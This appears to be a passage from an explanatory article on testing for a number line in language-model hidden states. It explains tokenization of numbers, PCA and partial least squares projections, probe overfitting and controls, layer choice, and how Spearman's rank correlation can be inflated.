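# Do language models place numbers in order? Testing for a number line in hidden states with PCA, PLS and rank correlation

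## What it means for a language model to hold numbers in order

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The network turns each piece of text, including numbers, into a vector. This is a list of thousands of values, which the network revises step by step before producing an answer. Some researchers study whether the vectors for 1, 2, 3 and so on lie in numerical order along some direction, like the marks on a ruler. They call this arrangement a number line. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reduced the vectors from several openly available models to a single axis and measured how well the order along it matched the order of the numbers.

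### From a written number to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of character strings. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together in a sample of text. The resulting vocabulary works well enough for words but is haphazard for numbers. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found no clear pattern in which three-digit strings had their own token in GPT-3. For example, 710 might have one while 711 did not.

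Developers have since imposed two common rules for splitting numbers into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and break longer numbers into chunks of three from the left. Newer Llama models also have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). PaLM, the first two Llama generations, Mistral and Qwen use one token per digit. Outsiders have to infer the rule for closed models. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a September 2026 check on two Claude models in which the token count rose at the first digit of a long number and at every third digit after that, up to the fortieth, which is consistent with groups of three.

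The difference shows up already in small numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives these token counts (Mistral and Phi spend one extra token on a leading space):

| Number | Llama-3 | Gemma, Qwen | Mistral, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At each layer, Llama-3 has one vector for 427, while Qwen has three, for 4, 2 and 7, so a researcher has to choose which token's vector to use. The 4 is a poor choice because these models process text from left to right, and its vector is the same whether the number turns out to be 427 or 4,999. Researchers usually take the last digit, or a later token such as an equals sign. When numbers are split into digits, larger ones also tend to take more tokens, so an axis that tracked only a number's length would look partly ordered by size.

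Splitting numbers into chunks of three digits creates a different problem, because the same token can stand for different amounts. The number 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, so the token 830 stands for 8,300,000 here but for 830 when it stands alone. Singh and Strouse showed that the grouping affects how well a model does arithmetic. When they added commas so that the digits were grouped from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on long additions rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

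### How a hidden state arises

Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Some models add a second vector that marks the token's position. The result then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the update, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets it out, is

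h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(h_mid)

leaving aside some rescaling. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. At any layer it equals the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added, a property that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats as central to this kind of research because it lets researchers trace a hidden state back to its parts. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from the scores into probabilities for the next token.

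Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and its hidden states are vectors of 4,096 values. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured each number's vector at 33 points, the embedding and each of the 32 layers. "The vector for 7" is therefore imprecise, because the vector depends on the layer and the context. In this model the embedding of 7 is the same in "7 apples" and "on March 7", but from the first layer on, attention mixes in information from the preceding text, so the two hidden states differ.

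### Why order does not come for free

Training adjusts all these values to reduce a loss, and the standard loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If the next token is 2 and the model assigned it a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the other 0.4 went to 1 or to 9. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don't Guess*, describe this as a nominal scale, in which numbers serve as names. They add that a model learns the embeddings of number tokens in the same way as those of any other token, so it has to recover the structure of numbers from its data.

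Nothing in this training procedure requires the vector for 7 to lie between those for 6 and 8. If someone swapped the symbols 3 and 7 throughout the corpus, training would run just as well, and any number line that emerged would have the symbol 3 between 6 and 8. Any order therefore has to come from how people use the symbols. Page numbers, prices, dates and statements that one quantity exceeds another could all produce it, and a model may well predict such text better if its vectors reflect size. We can only find out whether this happens, and in which models, by testing them.

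Zausinger and colleagues also added the missing requirement, a loss term that grows with the numerical distance between the prediction and the correct answer. If the answer is 4, a guess of 5 adds less to the loss than a guess of 9. One version of the term raised the accuracy of T5, an older Google language model, from 64% to 75% on a test of mathematics questions. But the term still acts only on the output probabilities, so a model could satisfy it with many different arrangements of hidden states.

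### The order condition

Let x be a number and f(x) the hidden state that a model forms for it, with the prompt, token and layer fixed in advance. The hidden state is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is 4,096 in the example above. A projection T turns that point into a single coordinate, T(f(x)), by multiplying each of the d values by a weight and adding the products. This coordinate is the position of x on the axis. AlQuabeh and colleagues get the weights from principal component analysis or partial least squares, two standard methods that choose the axis by different criteria.

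A set of numbers forms a number line on this axis if, for every pair in the set,

x₁ < x₂ implies T(f(x₁)) < T(f(x₂)),

or if, for every pair, x₁ < x₂ implies T(f(x₁)) > T(f(x₂)).

The coordinates can either rise or fall as the numbers increase, because the sign of the weights is arbitrary and multiplying them all by −1 reverses the axis. But they can't change direction partway along. The numbers 6, 7 and 8 are in order if their coordinates are 1.1, 1.9 and 2.0, even though 7 and 8 are close together, but not if their coordinates are 1.1, 2.3 and 2.0. Since one swapped pair among hundreds of numbers is enough to fail, studies report a degree of agreement, usually Spearman's rank correlation, rather than a yes or no.

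The condition is about a particular T. This matters because, when there are more dimensions than numbers and the points are in no special arrangement, some choice of weights will produce any set of coordinates, whether perfectly ordered or randomly shuffled. In Cacioli's test, which used 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe (a linear model trained to predict the size of the number from the hidden state) fitted perfectly at every layer, so its fit couldn't help choose among layers. The existence of an ordered axis is therefore not a discovery by itself. A result means little unless we know how the researchers chose the axis and whether it also orders numbers they didn't use to choose it.

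### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that a model "has a number line" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. It may help to picture the runners after a race, each wearing a bib that shows their finishing place.

The weakest claim is that a number's value can be read out of the hidden states. Hidden states can carry this information without being arranged in numerical order. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered the remainders of the numbers 0 to 999 after division from their embeddings, almost without error for some divisors. In the simplest case, division by 2, an axis that separates odd from even numbers puts 6 and 8 together and 7 far away. Position on that axis gives information about a number but doesn't follow numerical order.

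Order along an axis, the condition defined above, is a stronger claim. It means that the coordinates follow numerical order, with gaps of any width, like the runners lined up by finishing place. If this holds exactly, no two numbers share a coordinate, so anyone with a list of the coordinates can recover the number. But being able to recover the number doesn't imply that the coordinates are in order, as the odd and even numbers show.

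Numbers are evenly spaced on an axis if equal differences between them give equal distances, which means that the coordinate T(f(x)) equals a + bx for some fixed a and b, with b not zero. Numbers can be in perfect order without being evenly spaced. If 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 have the coordinates 0, 1, 2 and 3, for example, equal steps represent equal ratios, which is logarithmic spacing. Finger counting also has order without even spacing. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, a study of a community in Papua New Guinea, points out that on an open hand the tip of the thumb is further from the index finger than the index finger is from the middle finger, although each gap stands for one unit.

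The last claim is that the model uses the axis. None of the other claims implies this one, because a model whose hidden states place numbers in order along an axis may still rely on other information to produce its answers. Researchers can test for use with activation patching, in which they change a hidden state while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Cacioli found two models whose hidden states arranged durations and lengths in a regular, compressed pattern, yet both did no better than chance when asked which of two durations or lengths was greater.

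### Where the hypothesis came from

The idea of a mental number line is much older than language models. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how educated adults can tell, with almost no uncertainty, which of two digits is larger. People might recall the answer, count from one digit to the other, or compare the digits much as they compare two lengths. The response times favoured something like the last explanation. People were slower and made more errors when the digits were close in value, so comparing 1 with 2 took longer than comparing 1 with 9. Psychologists call this the distance effect, and many later studies have replicated it. There is also a size effect, in which small numbers are easier to compare than large numbers the same distance apart, so people compare 1 with 2 faster than 8 with 9.

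Both effects fit Weber's law, which Ernst Weber found in the nineteenth century for sensations such as loudness. Under this law, the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the starting amount, ΔS/S = k. If k is 0.20, a person can just tell 12 dots from 10 but needs 120 to notice a difference from 100. Gustav Fechner explained the law by supposing that the mind registers the logarithm of a quantity with a constant amount of noise. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 12 are as far apart as 100 and 120.

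In *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003), Dehaene noted that an evenly spaced scale predicts the same behaviour as a logarithmic one if its noise grows in proportion to the number. The gap between 100 and 120 is ten times as wide as the gap between 10 and 12, but the noise is also ten times as large. He thought behaviour alone could hardly separate the two accounts, so he turned to recordings from the brains of two monkeys. The responses of number-sensitive neurons took a simpler shape on a logarithmic axis, though a power function fitted them nearly as well.

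Five years later, in *Log or Linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues asked 33 Mundurucu, members of an Amazonian people with little formal schooling, to place quantities on a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right. They kept the quantities in order but gave more room to the small ones, and the middle of their line fell at 3 or 4, near the logarithmic midpoint of about 3.2 (the square root of 10). American adults evenly spaced number words in English and Spanish and sets of one to ten dots, but their responses were also compressed for larger sets of dots and for series of tones. The account is disputed even for people. In *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016) argued that people store number symbols in a network of meanings, more like a mental dictionary than a scale. They found that the size effect depended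 mainly on how often a symbol occurs, not on the ratio of the values.

AlQuabeh and colleagues took their hypothesis from this literature. They used the logarithm as a working description of the human scale and asked whether a model's T(f(x)) keeps numbers in order and compresses the large ones in the same way. The earlier findings come from response times, pointing tasks and recordings from monkeys, so they don't show whether a network trained to predict text has an evenly spaced number line, a compressed one or none.

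## Reducing hidden states to one axis with PCA and PLS

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the weights for an axis from the hidden states alone, while partial least squares (PLS) also uses the number paired with each hidden state. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data, and PLS can produce a nearly perfect ordering even when the data have no order.

PCA and PLS both start from a matrix X of hidden states. To build it, a researcher runs n numbers through a model and records one hidden state for each, always at the same layer and token. Each hidden state is a row of X, so X has n rows and d columns, where d is the length of a hidden state. The numbers themselves form a list y with n entries. The researcher then centres the data by subtracting each column's average from that column of X, and the average of y from y. Centring X removes whatever all the hidden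 states have in common, such as features that come from the shared wording of the prompt. From here on, X and y are the centred versions.

An axis is a list w of d weights. Only its direction matters, so both methods scale w to a unit vector, whose squared weights add up to 1. The product t = Xw is a list of n coordinates, one for each number.

### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the unit vector w that spreads the coordinates out most, which means that it maximises their variance,

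‖Xw‖² / n.

The solution is an eigenvector of the matrix XᵀX, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue λ that gives the amount of stretching, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, or PC1. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and so on. The explained variance of PC1 is its share of the total,

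λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

A share of 1 would mean that all the hidden states lie on one straight line.

PCA does not use the list y, so a PC1 that explains 60% of the variance may follow the size of the numbers, the length of the prompt or something nobody has thought of. We cannot tell which from the percentage alone. The percentage also depends on the number of points. After centring, n points span at most n − 1 directions, so PC1 explains at least a third of the variance when there are four points, but could explain as little as 1% when there are 101. This makes percentages hard to compare between studies that used different numbers of points.

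PCA does not use y, so which end of the axis counts as positive is arbitrary. A rank correlation of −0.97 between PC1 and the numbers is therefore as good as one of 0.97. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) take the absolute value whenever they score order along a first principal component.

### Partial least squares

PLS comes from statistics for chemistry. Wold, Sjöström and Eriksson (2001) describe it in *PLS-regression* as a way to relate two tables of data with a linear model, and recommend it for data with many noisy columns that partly duplicate one another. Hidden states fit that description, and they also tend to have more columns than a study has numbers. Ordinary regression then has no unique solution, because infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. PLS avoids this problem by building its solution one component at a time.

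The first weight vector is

w₁ = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖.

Each entry of Xᵀy belongs to one of the d columns. To get it, one multiplies every number in y by the value in that column for the same number and adds up the products. The entry is large and positive if the column rises with the numbers, large and negative if it falls, and near zero if it does neither. The columns that move with the numbers therefore get the most weight. Among all unit vectors, w₁ is the one whose coordinates t₁ = Xw₁ have the greatest covariance with y. Covariance is a product of three things:

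covariance(t, y) = correlation(t, y) × spread(t) × spread(y).

The spread of y is fixed, so PLS trades off correlation with the numbers against spread along the axis. Ordinary regression maximizes only the correlation, and PCA maximizes only the spread.

To get a second component, PLS first removes from X everything that the first one accounts for, a step called deflation. It computes p₁ = Xᵀt₁ / (t₁ᵀt₁), which measures how strongly each column of X follows t₁, and replaces X by X − t₁p₁ᵀ. It then finds the second component from the new X by the same rule as the first. *The Collinearity Problem in Linear Regression* (Wold, Ruhe and colleagues, 1984), an early account of PLS, uses cross-validation to choose the number of components. The researcher repeatedly leaves out part of the data, predicts it from the rest, and keeps the number that predicts best.

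A regression of y on the components then gives a prediction ŷ for each number. The usual measure of its quality is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the numbers. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0. On the data used for the fit R² can't fall below 0, but on new data it can, if the predictions are worse than the average.

A fit with several components still predicts size along a single axis. Each component is a weighted sum of the d values in a hidden state, and the prediction ŷ is a weighted sum of the components, so ŷ is also a weighted sum of the d values. A language model may therefore have a number line even if it takes five components to predict size from its hidden states. AlQuabeh and colleagues use only the first component for their one-dimensional test.

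Unlike PCA, PLS fixes the sign of the axis, so the first component's correlation with y is never negative on the fitted data. A negative correlation on new numbers means the fit has failed, and taking the absolute value would hide this.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied how models represent facts such as birth years and city populations. They wanted directions that vary with the model's answers, so they chose PLS, which is supervised, over PCA, which doesn't use the answers. Their y is the number the model gives when asked, whether or not it is correct.

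The choice of y also affects the axis. AlQuabeh and colleagues use the plain numbers, while Cacioli trained a probe on their logarithms. For the numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the centred plain values are about −277, −268, −178 and 722. The values for 1 and 10 are so close that swapping their hidden states would barely change the PLS axis, which mostly separates 1,000 from the rest. With base-10 logarithms, the centred values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the step from 1 to 10 counts as much as the step from 100 to 1,000. A PLS axis fitted to plain numbers over a wide range can therefore order the small ones badly even if the hidden states preserve their order well.

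### Four numbers and two features

A small hypothetical example shows how PCA and PLS differ. Suppose that each hidden state has only two values. One grows with the number. The other is a nuisance feature that 1 and 4 share and 2 and 3 lack, such as being a square number.

| Number | Nuisance feature | Size feature | Coordinate on PC1 | Coordinate on PLS axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1.5 |
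| 2 | −3 | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

The nuisance column already averages 0. The size column averages 2.5, so centring turns it into −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The squared entries then add up to 36 in the nuisance column and 5 in the size column. The products of the columns' matching entries add up to 0, so the features are uncorrelated and the principal components are the features themselves. PC1 is the nuisance feature, which explains 36/41 of the variance, or 88%. It does not put the numbers in order, since 1 and 4 share a coordinate, as do 2 and 3, and its rank correlation with the numbers is 0.

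For PLS, y is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the same as the centred size column. Xᵀy is 0 for the nuisance feature and 5 for size, so PLS puts all the weight on size. The resulting axis puts the numbers in perfect order, with an R² of 1, but explains only 12% of the variance in the hidden states.

So a high order score on PC1 means that size, or something correlated with it, varies more than anything else among these hidden states. A PLS axis with a high score that holds up on new numbers shows only that size is present. The PCA result is harder to get, but a failure on PC1 is weak evidence that size is absent. If we shrink the nuisance feature from ±3 to ±1, its squares add up to 4, less than the size feature's 5. PC1 then switches to the size feature and orders the numbers perfectly, although the size feature hasn't changed.

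Real hidden states are more like the first version of the example. When Heinzerling and Inui predicted numerical facts from hidden states, they needed 50 to 100 principal components for a good prediction but only 2 to 17 PLS components, so the information lay mostly outside the directions of greatest variance.

PLS can also give a poor order, because it favours features with a large spread as well as those that correlate with the number. If the nuisance feature instead marks odd and even numbers, with the values 3, −3, 3 and −3, it has a slight downward trend. Its spread is large enough that Xᵀy becomes −6 for the nuisance feature and 5 for size. Before scaling, the coordinates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −25.5, 15.5, −15.5 and 25.5, which puts 3 before 2. The R² is only 0.42, even though one feature contains the exact size of every number. Adding a second component brings R² to 1. A poor order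 on the first PLS component is therefore weak evidence that size is missing, and it is worth checking the order of ŷ with more components before concluding that it is.

### How PLS finds order in noise

Overfitting is a more serious problem for PLS. The weights in w₁ depend on y, so the coordinates are guaranteed to agree with that same y to some extent. With thousands of columns, this effect is very large. The calculation below is a rough illustration, not a result from the literature.

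Let every entry of X be random noise with variance 1, with no connection to the numbers, and scale y so that its squares add up to 1. Write xᵢ for the hidden state of number i. Leaving out the scaling of w₁, its coordinate on the first PLS axis is

tᵢ = yᵢ‖xᵢ‖² + Σₖ yₖ(xᵢ · xₖ), where k runs over all the other numbers.

The term yᵢ‖xᵢ‖² arises because number i helped to set the weights. Since ‖xᵢ‖² is the sum of d squares that average 1, this term is close to d·yᵢ, which is the correct answer multiplied by a constant. The sum over the other numbers is noise with a variance of about d. Across all n numbers, the squares of the correct part add up to d² and those of the noise to about nd, so the correlation between the coordinates and y is about

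d / √(d² + nd) = √(d / (d + n)).

For 100 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, this correlation is 0.99, so a plot of the coordinates would look like an excellent number line. But a new number wasn't used to set the weights, so its coordinate contains only the noise. The expected correlation on held-out numbers is zero, and with 100 of them it would typically vary by about 0.1 in either direction by chance.

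Hidden states are not pure noise, and their variance is far from evenly spread over the d directions. For the formula, what counts is an effective number of dimensions,

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λ are the variances along the principal components. D equals d if all of them are the same and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. In the four-number example, it is about 1.3. Heinzerling and Inui cite estimates of roughly 10 to 70 for the intrinsic dimension of various language models, though not the ones they tested. Intrinsic dimension is a different measure from D, so these values give only an idea of the range. The correlation that PLS would find between noise and the numbers it was fitted to is then:

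| Effective dimensions | 26 numbers | 100 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 70 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Overfitting is much milder with few effective dimensions and many numbers, but with 26 numbers it is large in every row. These values are for one component, and each further component brings the fit to the training numbers closer to perfect.

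Bassi and Tomar's results show how large the gap between training and held-out R² can be. They took 5,000 hidden states of numbers in ordinary web text, labelled each with the number's power of ten, and fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to 4,000 of them. On those 4,000, R² was above 0.93 in all three models. On the other 1,000, R² at the best layer was 0.54 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.69 for Qwen3-4B. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B it was negative, so the probe predicted new numbers worse than a constant guess. Ridge regression uses the labels in the same way as PLS and needs the same precautions.

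PCA doesn't have this problem. It doesn't use y, so in pure noise PC1 has an expected correlation of zero with the numbers, even on the data used to find it.

### Held-out numbers and shuffled labels

The obvious remedy is to fit the axis on some numbers and score the order on others. The split should be by number. If a study puts each number into several sentences and holds out only some of the sentences, then 47 appears in both the fitting and test sets, and a probe that has memorised its position will place it correctly without having learned anything about size.

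Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. Their probes predicted parts of speech, instead of numbers, from the vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model. They also gave the probes a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred. The model's vectors can't reflect these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

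A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could have got nearly all of its score by memorising, even though its accuracy on the real task was almost the same as the linear probe's. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Restricting it to ten dimensions raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Using a single PLS component is a similar restriction, but the noise calculation shows that one component is still enough to overfit badly when there are few numbers.

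The equivalent for a number line is to shuffle y, so that the hidden state of 7 might get the label 52, and rerun the whole procedure. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores the procedure produces when there is no order to find. If the shuffled fits reach 0.99 on the fitted numbers, the same score with the real labels is not evidence of order. On held-out numbers the shuffled scores should scatter around zero, and if they don't, information is leaking between the two sets.

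Heinzerling and Inui ran controls with shuffled labels and with random hidden states. With 1,000 entities and the 5,120 dimensions of Llama 2 13B, the noise formula gives an R² of 0.84 for a single component on the fitted entities. The real R² was at least 0.79 for five of their six properties and 0.43 for elevation, so these values alone could not rule out a fit to noise. However, none of the controls produced a predictive set of directions, and when Heinzerling and Inui projected entities that the fit had not used, the values still rose in a clear direction for every property except elevation.

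Researchers disagree about what this kind of control can establish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but argues that Hewitt and Liang's control task is unlike language, because it always gives "love" the same tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb in real English, and because the best strategy for random tags is pure memorisation. Ambiguity matters less for numbers, since 7 always has the same value, but the randomness is still a problem. Shuffling destroys every regular relation between the hidden states and y, including the one that comes from length, so an axis that tracked only length would easily beat the shuffled control, even on held-out numbers. To address this, AlQuabeh and colleagues separately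 ran random letter strings of matching lengths through the same procedure.

Shuffling labels only within groups can also help rule out simpler explanations for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching with a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps any advantage from position and removes everything else. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control. A study of number lines could shuffle values only among numbers with the same number of digits. The shuffled values would still grow with length, so if the true values scored higher, the difference would have to come from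 order among numbers of the same length.

### Single hidden states or one average per number

Studies also differ in what each row of X contains. AlQuabeh and colleagues use a single hidden state per row. Each of their prompts has a few randomly chosen example numbers before the number of interest, so the rows vary with the examples as well as the number. Cacioli puts every number into the same five sentences and averages the five hidden states. Bassi and Tomar average all hidden states with the same label, which for numbers means one average for each power of ten.

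Averaging hidden states over sentences can change which direction PCA finds. If the nuisance feature in the four-number example depends on the sentence instead of the number, again with values of 3 or −3, its variance is 9 and that of the size feature is 1.25. With single hidden states, PC1 is therefore still the nuisance feature. If we average each number over ten randomly chosen sentences, the variance of the nuisance feature falls to about 0.9, so PC1 becomes the size axis and explains about 58% of the variance among the averages. If every number appears in the same sentences, as in Cacioli's study, a sentence that shifts all hidden states by the same amount also shifts all the averages equally, and centring removes the shift completely.

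This makes an ordered PC1 easier to find among averages than among single hidden states, but also less meaningful. Bassi and Tomar point out that averages may lie close to a line while the individual hidden states do not. Suppose the averages for 6, 7 and 8 on some axis are 1, 2 and 3, and single hidden states scatter around them in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The averages are in order, but a randomly drawn hidden state for 6 will be higher on the axis than one for 7 about 44% of the time. A model processes one hidden state at a time and never has access to the average, so an axis like this would be of little use for comparing 6 with 7.

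Averages are still useful for describing how a model separates numbers when context is set aside. In Cacioli's study, averaging probably hid little, because the geometry was similar across sentences, with an agreement score of 0.95 to 0.99 out of 1. There is less reason to expect such close agreement in ordinary text, where the context varies far more.

### Choosing the layer

A study that reports a single score has to pick one layer. AlQuabeh and colleagues take the layer with the highest explained variance for PCA and the one with the highest R² for PLS.

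The PCA rule doesn't use y, so it can't favour layers that happen to put the numbers in order, but it can miss the best layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it selected layer 1, where the rank correlation was 0.41, while the PLS rule selected layer 4, where it was 0.93. These scores come from different layers, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the method. AlQuabeh and colleagues also advise caution, since other layers with similar explained variance may show similar trends.

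The rule for PLS is riskier because R² depends on y. On fitted data, it may select the layer with the most effective dimensions, where overfitting is easiest. If every layer fits perfectly, as in Cacioli's case, the rule can't distinguish between them. Held-out data reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the highest of many scores is partly due to chance. If 33 layers contained only noise and were independent of one another, the highest correlation on 100 held-out numbers would average about 0.2. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real inflation is smaller. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of numbers and reporting the score on another.

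Hewitt and Liang found that the choice of criterion can reverse the ranking of layers. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But it was also better at memorising random tags there, so its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was lower (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to. The same could happen with numbers, since early layers are close to the embeddings, where a token's identity is easy to read. In Bassi and Tomar's tests, the best layer for predicting a number's power of ten was 16 in Gemma-2-2B, 2 in Qwen3-4B and 0 in Gemma-2-9B.

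Other studies don't choose layers by fit. Heinzerling and Inui edited hidden states at various depths of Llama 2 7B to find where the edits most consistently changed the birth years it gave. The best region was between 20% and 40% of the way through the model, so they used 30% for every model and property, and acknowledged that a fuller search would probably find better layers. Cacioli committed in advance to the upper half of the layers and reported how many of those 16 met the criterion, so the result can't depend on a single layer that met it by chance.

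## Scoring order with Spearman's rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) measures how well the order of the coordinates on an axis matches numerical order. It runs from −1 for exactly reversed order to 1 for perfect order. It suits this purpose because it depends only on order, but it can exceed 0.9 even when the hidden states reflect only how many digits a number has.

### Calculating rho

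The first step is to replace every value by its rank, so that the smallest becomes 1, the next 2 and so on. Here are six numbers with made-up coordinates:

| Number | Coordinate | Rank of number | Rank of coordinate | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
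| 100 | 1.0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Rho is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, which means their covariance divided by the product of their spreads. If there are no ties, both columns contain the whole numbers from 1 to n, so their spreads are known in advance and the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

In the example, Σd² is 4 and n is 6, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886.

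When the coordinates are in random order, Σd² averages n(n² − 1)/6, which is 35 for six numbers. Rho is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the actual Σd² to this average, here 1 − 4/35.

With only six numbers, a rho of 0.886 can arise by chance. Six numbers can fall in 720 orders, and 24 of these (3.3%) have a rho of at least 0.886 or at most −0.886. For n randomly ordered numbers, rho has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six numbers and 0.10 for 100.

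Researchers usually report the absolute value of rho after PCA because the sign of the axis is arbitrary. The absolute value averages above zero even when the order is random. For example, Bassi and Tomar label numbers by their power of ten, from 0 to 8, and nine labels in random order would have an average absolute rho of about 0.3. A comparison with shuffled labels therefore has to use absolute values for the shuffled scores too.

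### What rho ignores

Rho doesn't change if we stretch or compress the axis in any way that keeps the order. Moving the coordinate of 50 from 1.1 to 1,000 would leave rho at 0.886, and so would replacing the six numbers by their logarithms. A researcher can therefore score order without first deciding whether the spacing should be even or logarithmic, but even a rho of 1 gives no information about the spacing. Rho also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between two swapped coordinates, as long as the ranks stay the same. The coordinates of 50 and 100 differ by only 0.1, which might be noise, but rho would be the same if 100 were at 0.4.

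Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points are to a straight line, so a perfectly ordered but strongly compressed number line can get a low score. For the six numbers and their coordinates, it is 0.79, but it rises to 0.94 if we take the logarithms of the numbers first.

Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The six numbers form 15 pairs, of which two are in the wrong order (2 with 5, and 50 with 100), so tau is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. If 50 and 100 were in the right order but 5 came before both 1 and 2, two pairs would still be wrong and tau would stay at 0.73. But rho would fall from 0.89 to 0.83, because it squares the differences in rank and 5 would be two places from where it belongs. AlQuabeh and colleagues write that rho "takes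 into account only the sign of the changes", which describes tau better.

Tied values each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise take up, so two values tied for third and fourth place both get 3.5. With ties, the short formula is not exact, and one has to calculate the correlation of the ranks directly. Coordinates rarely tie, since each is a sum of thousands of products, but labels often do. If a study labels numbers by their power of ten, 200 and 900 have the same label.

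Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, recommend another way to handle ties, which is to average rho over every possible way of breaking them. The statistician Maurice Kendall described this method in 1948, and an exact formula gives the average without drawing random orders. The two methods give different scores for the same data, and the difference can matter when many numbers share a label.

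### Why groups of numbers inflate rho

Studies that cover a wide range often sample numbers in groups of different magnitude. AlQuabeh and colleagues sampled the numbers from 1 to 20 and bands of 40 numbers around larger powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They calculated every published rho over all the sampled numbers together, and most of the scores were above 0.9.

The following calculation, which is not a published result, shows how high such a score can be when there is no order within the groups. Suppose that the groups themselves are in the right order on the axis, but that the numbers inside each group are in random order. No number is then outside its group's range of ranks, so all the disorder comes from inside the groups. A group of m numbers contributes (m³ − m)/6 to Σd² on average. If all N numbers were in random order, the average would be (N³ − N)/6. Since rho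 is 1 minus the ratio of actual to chance disorder, its expected value is

1 − Σ(m³ − m) / (N³ − N),

where the sum runs over the groups. The formula of Schütt and colleagues gives the same result if we treat the numbers in each group as tied. With G large groups of equal size, the expression is about 1 − 1/G².

If the numbers in each group share a single coordinate instead, the usual method of averaging tied ranks gives the square root of this expression. If the numbers inside each group are in exactly reversed order, the shortfall from 1 doubles, giving 1 − 2/G². The table also includes Kendall's tau. Pairs inside a randomly ordered group contribute nothing to tau on average.

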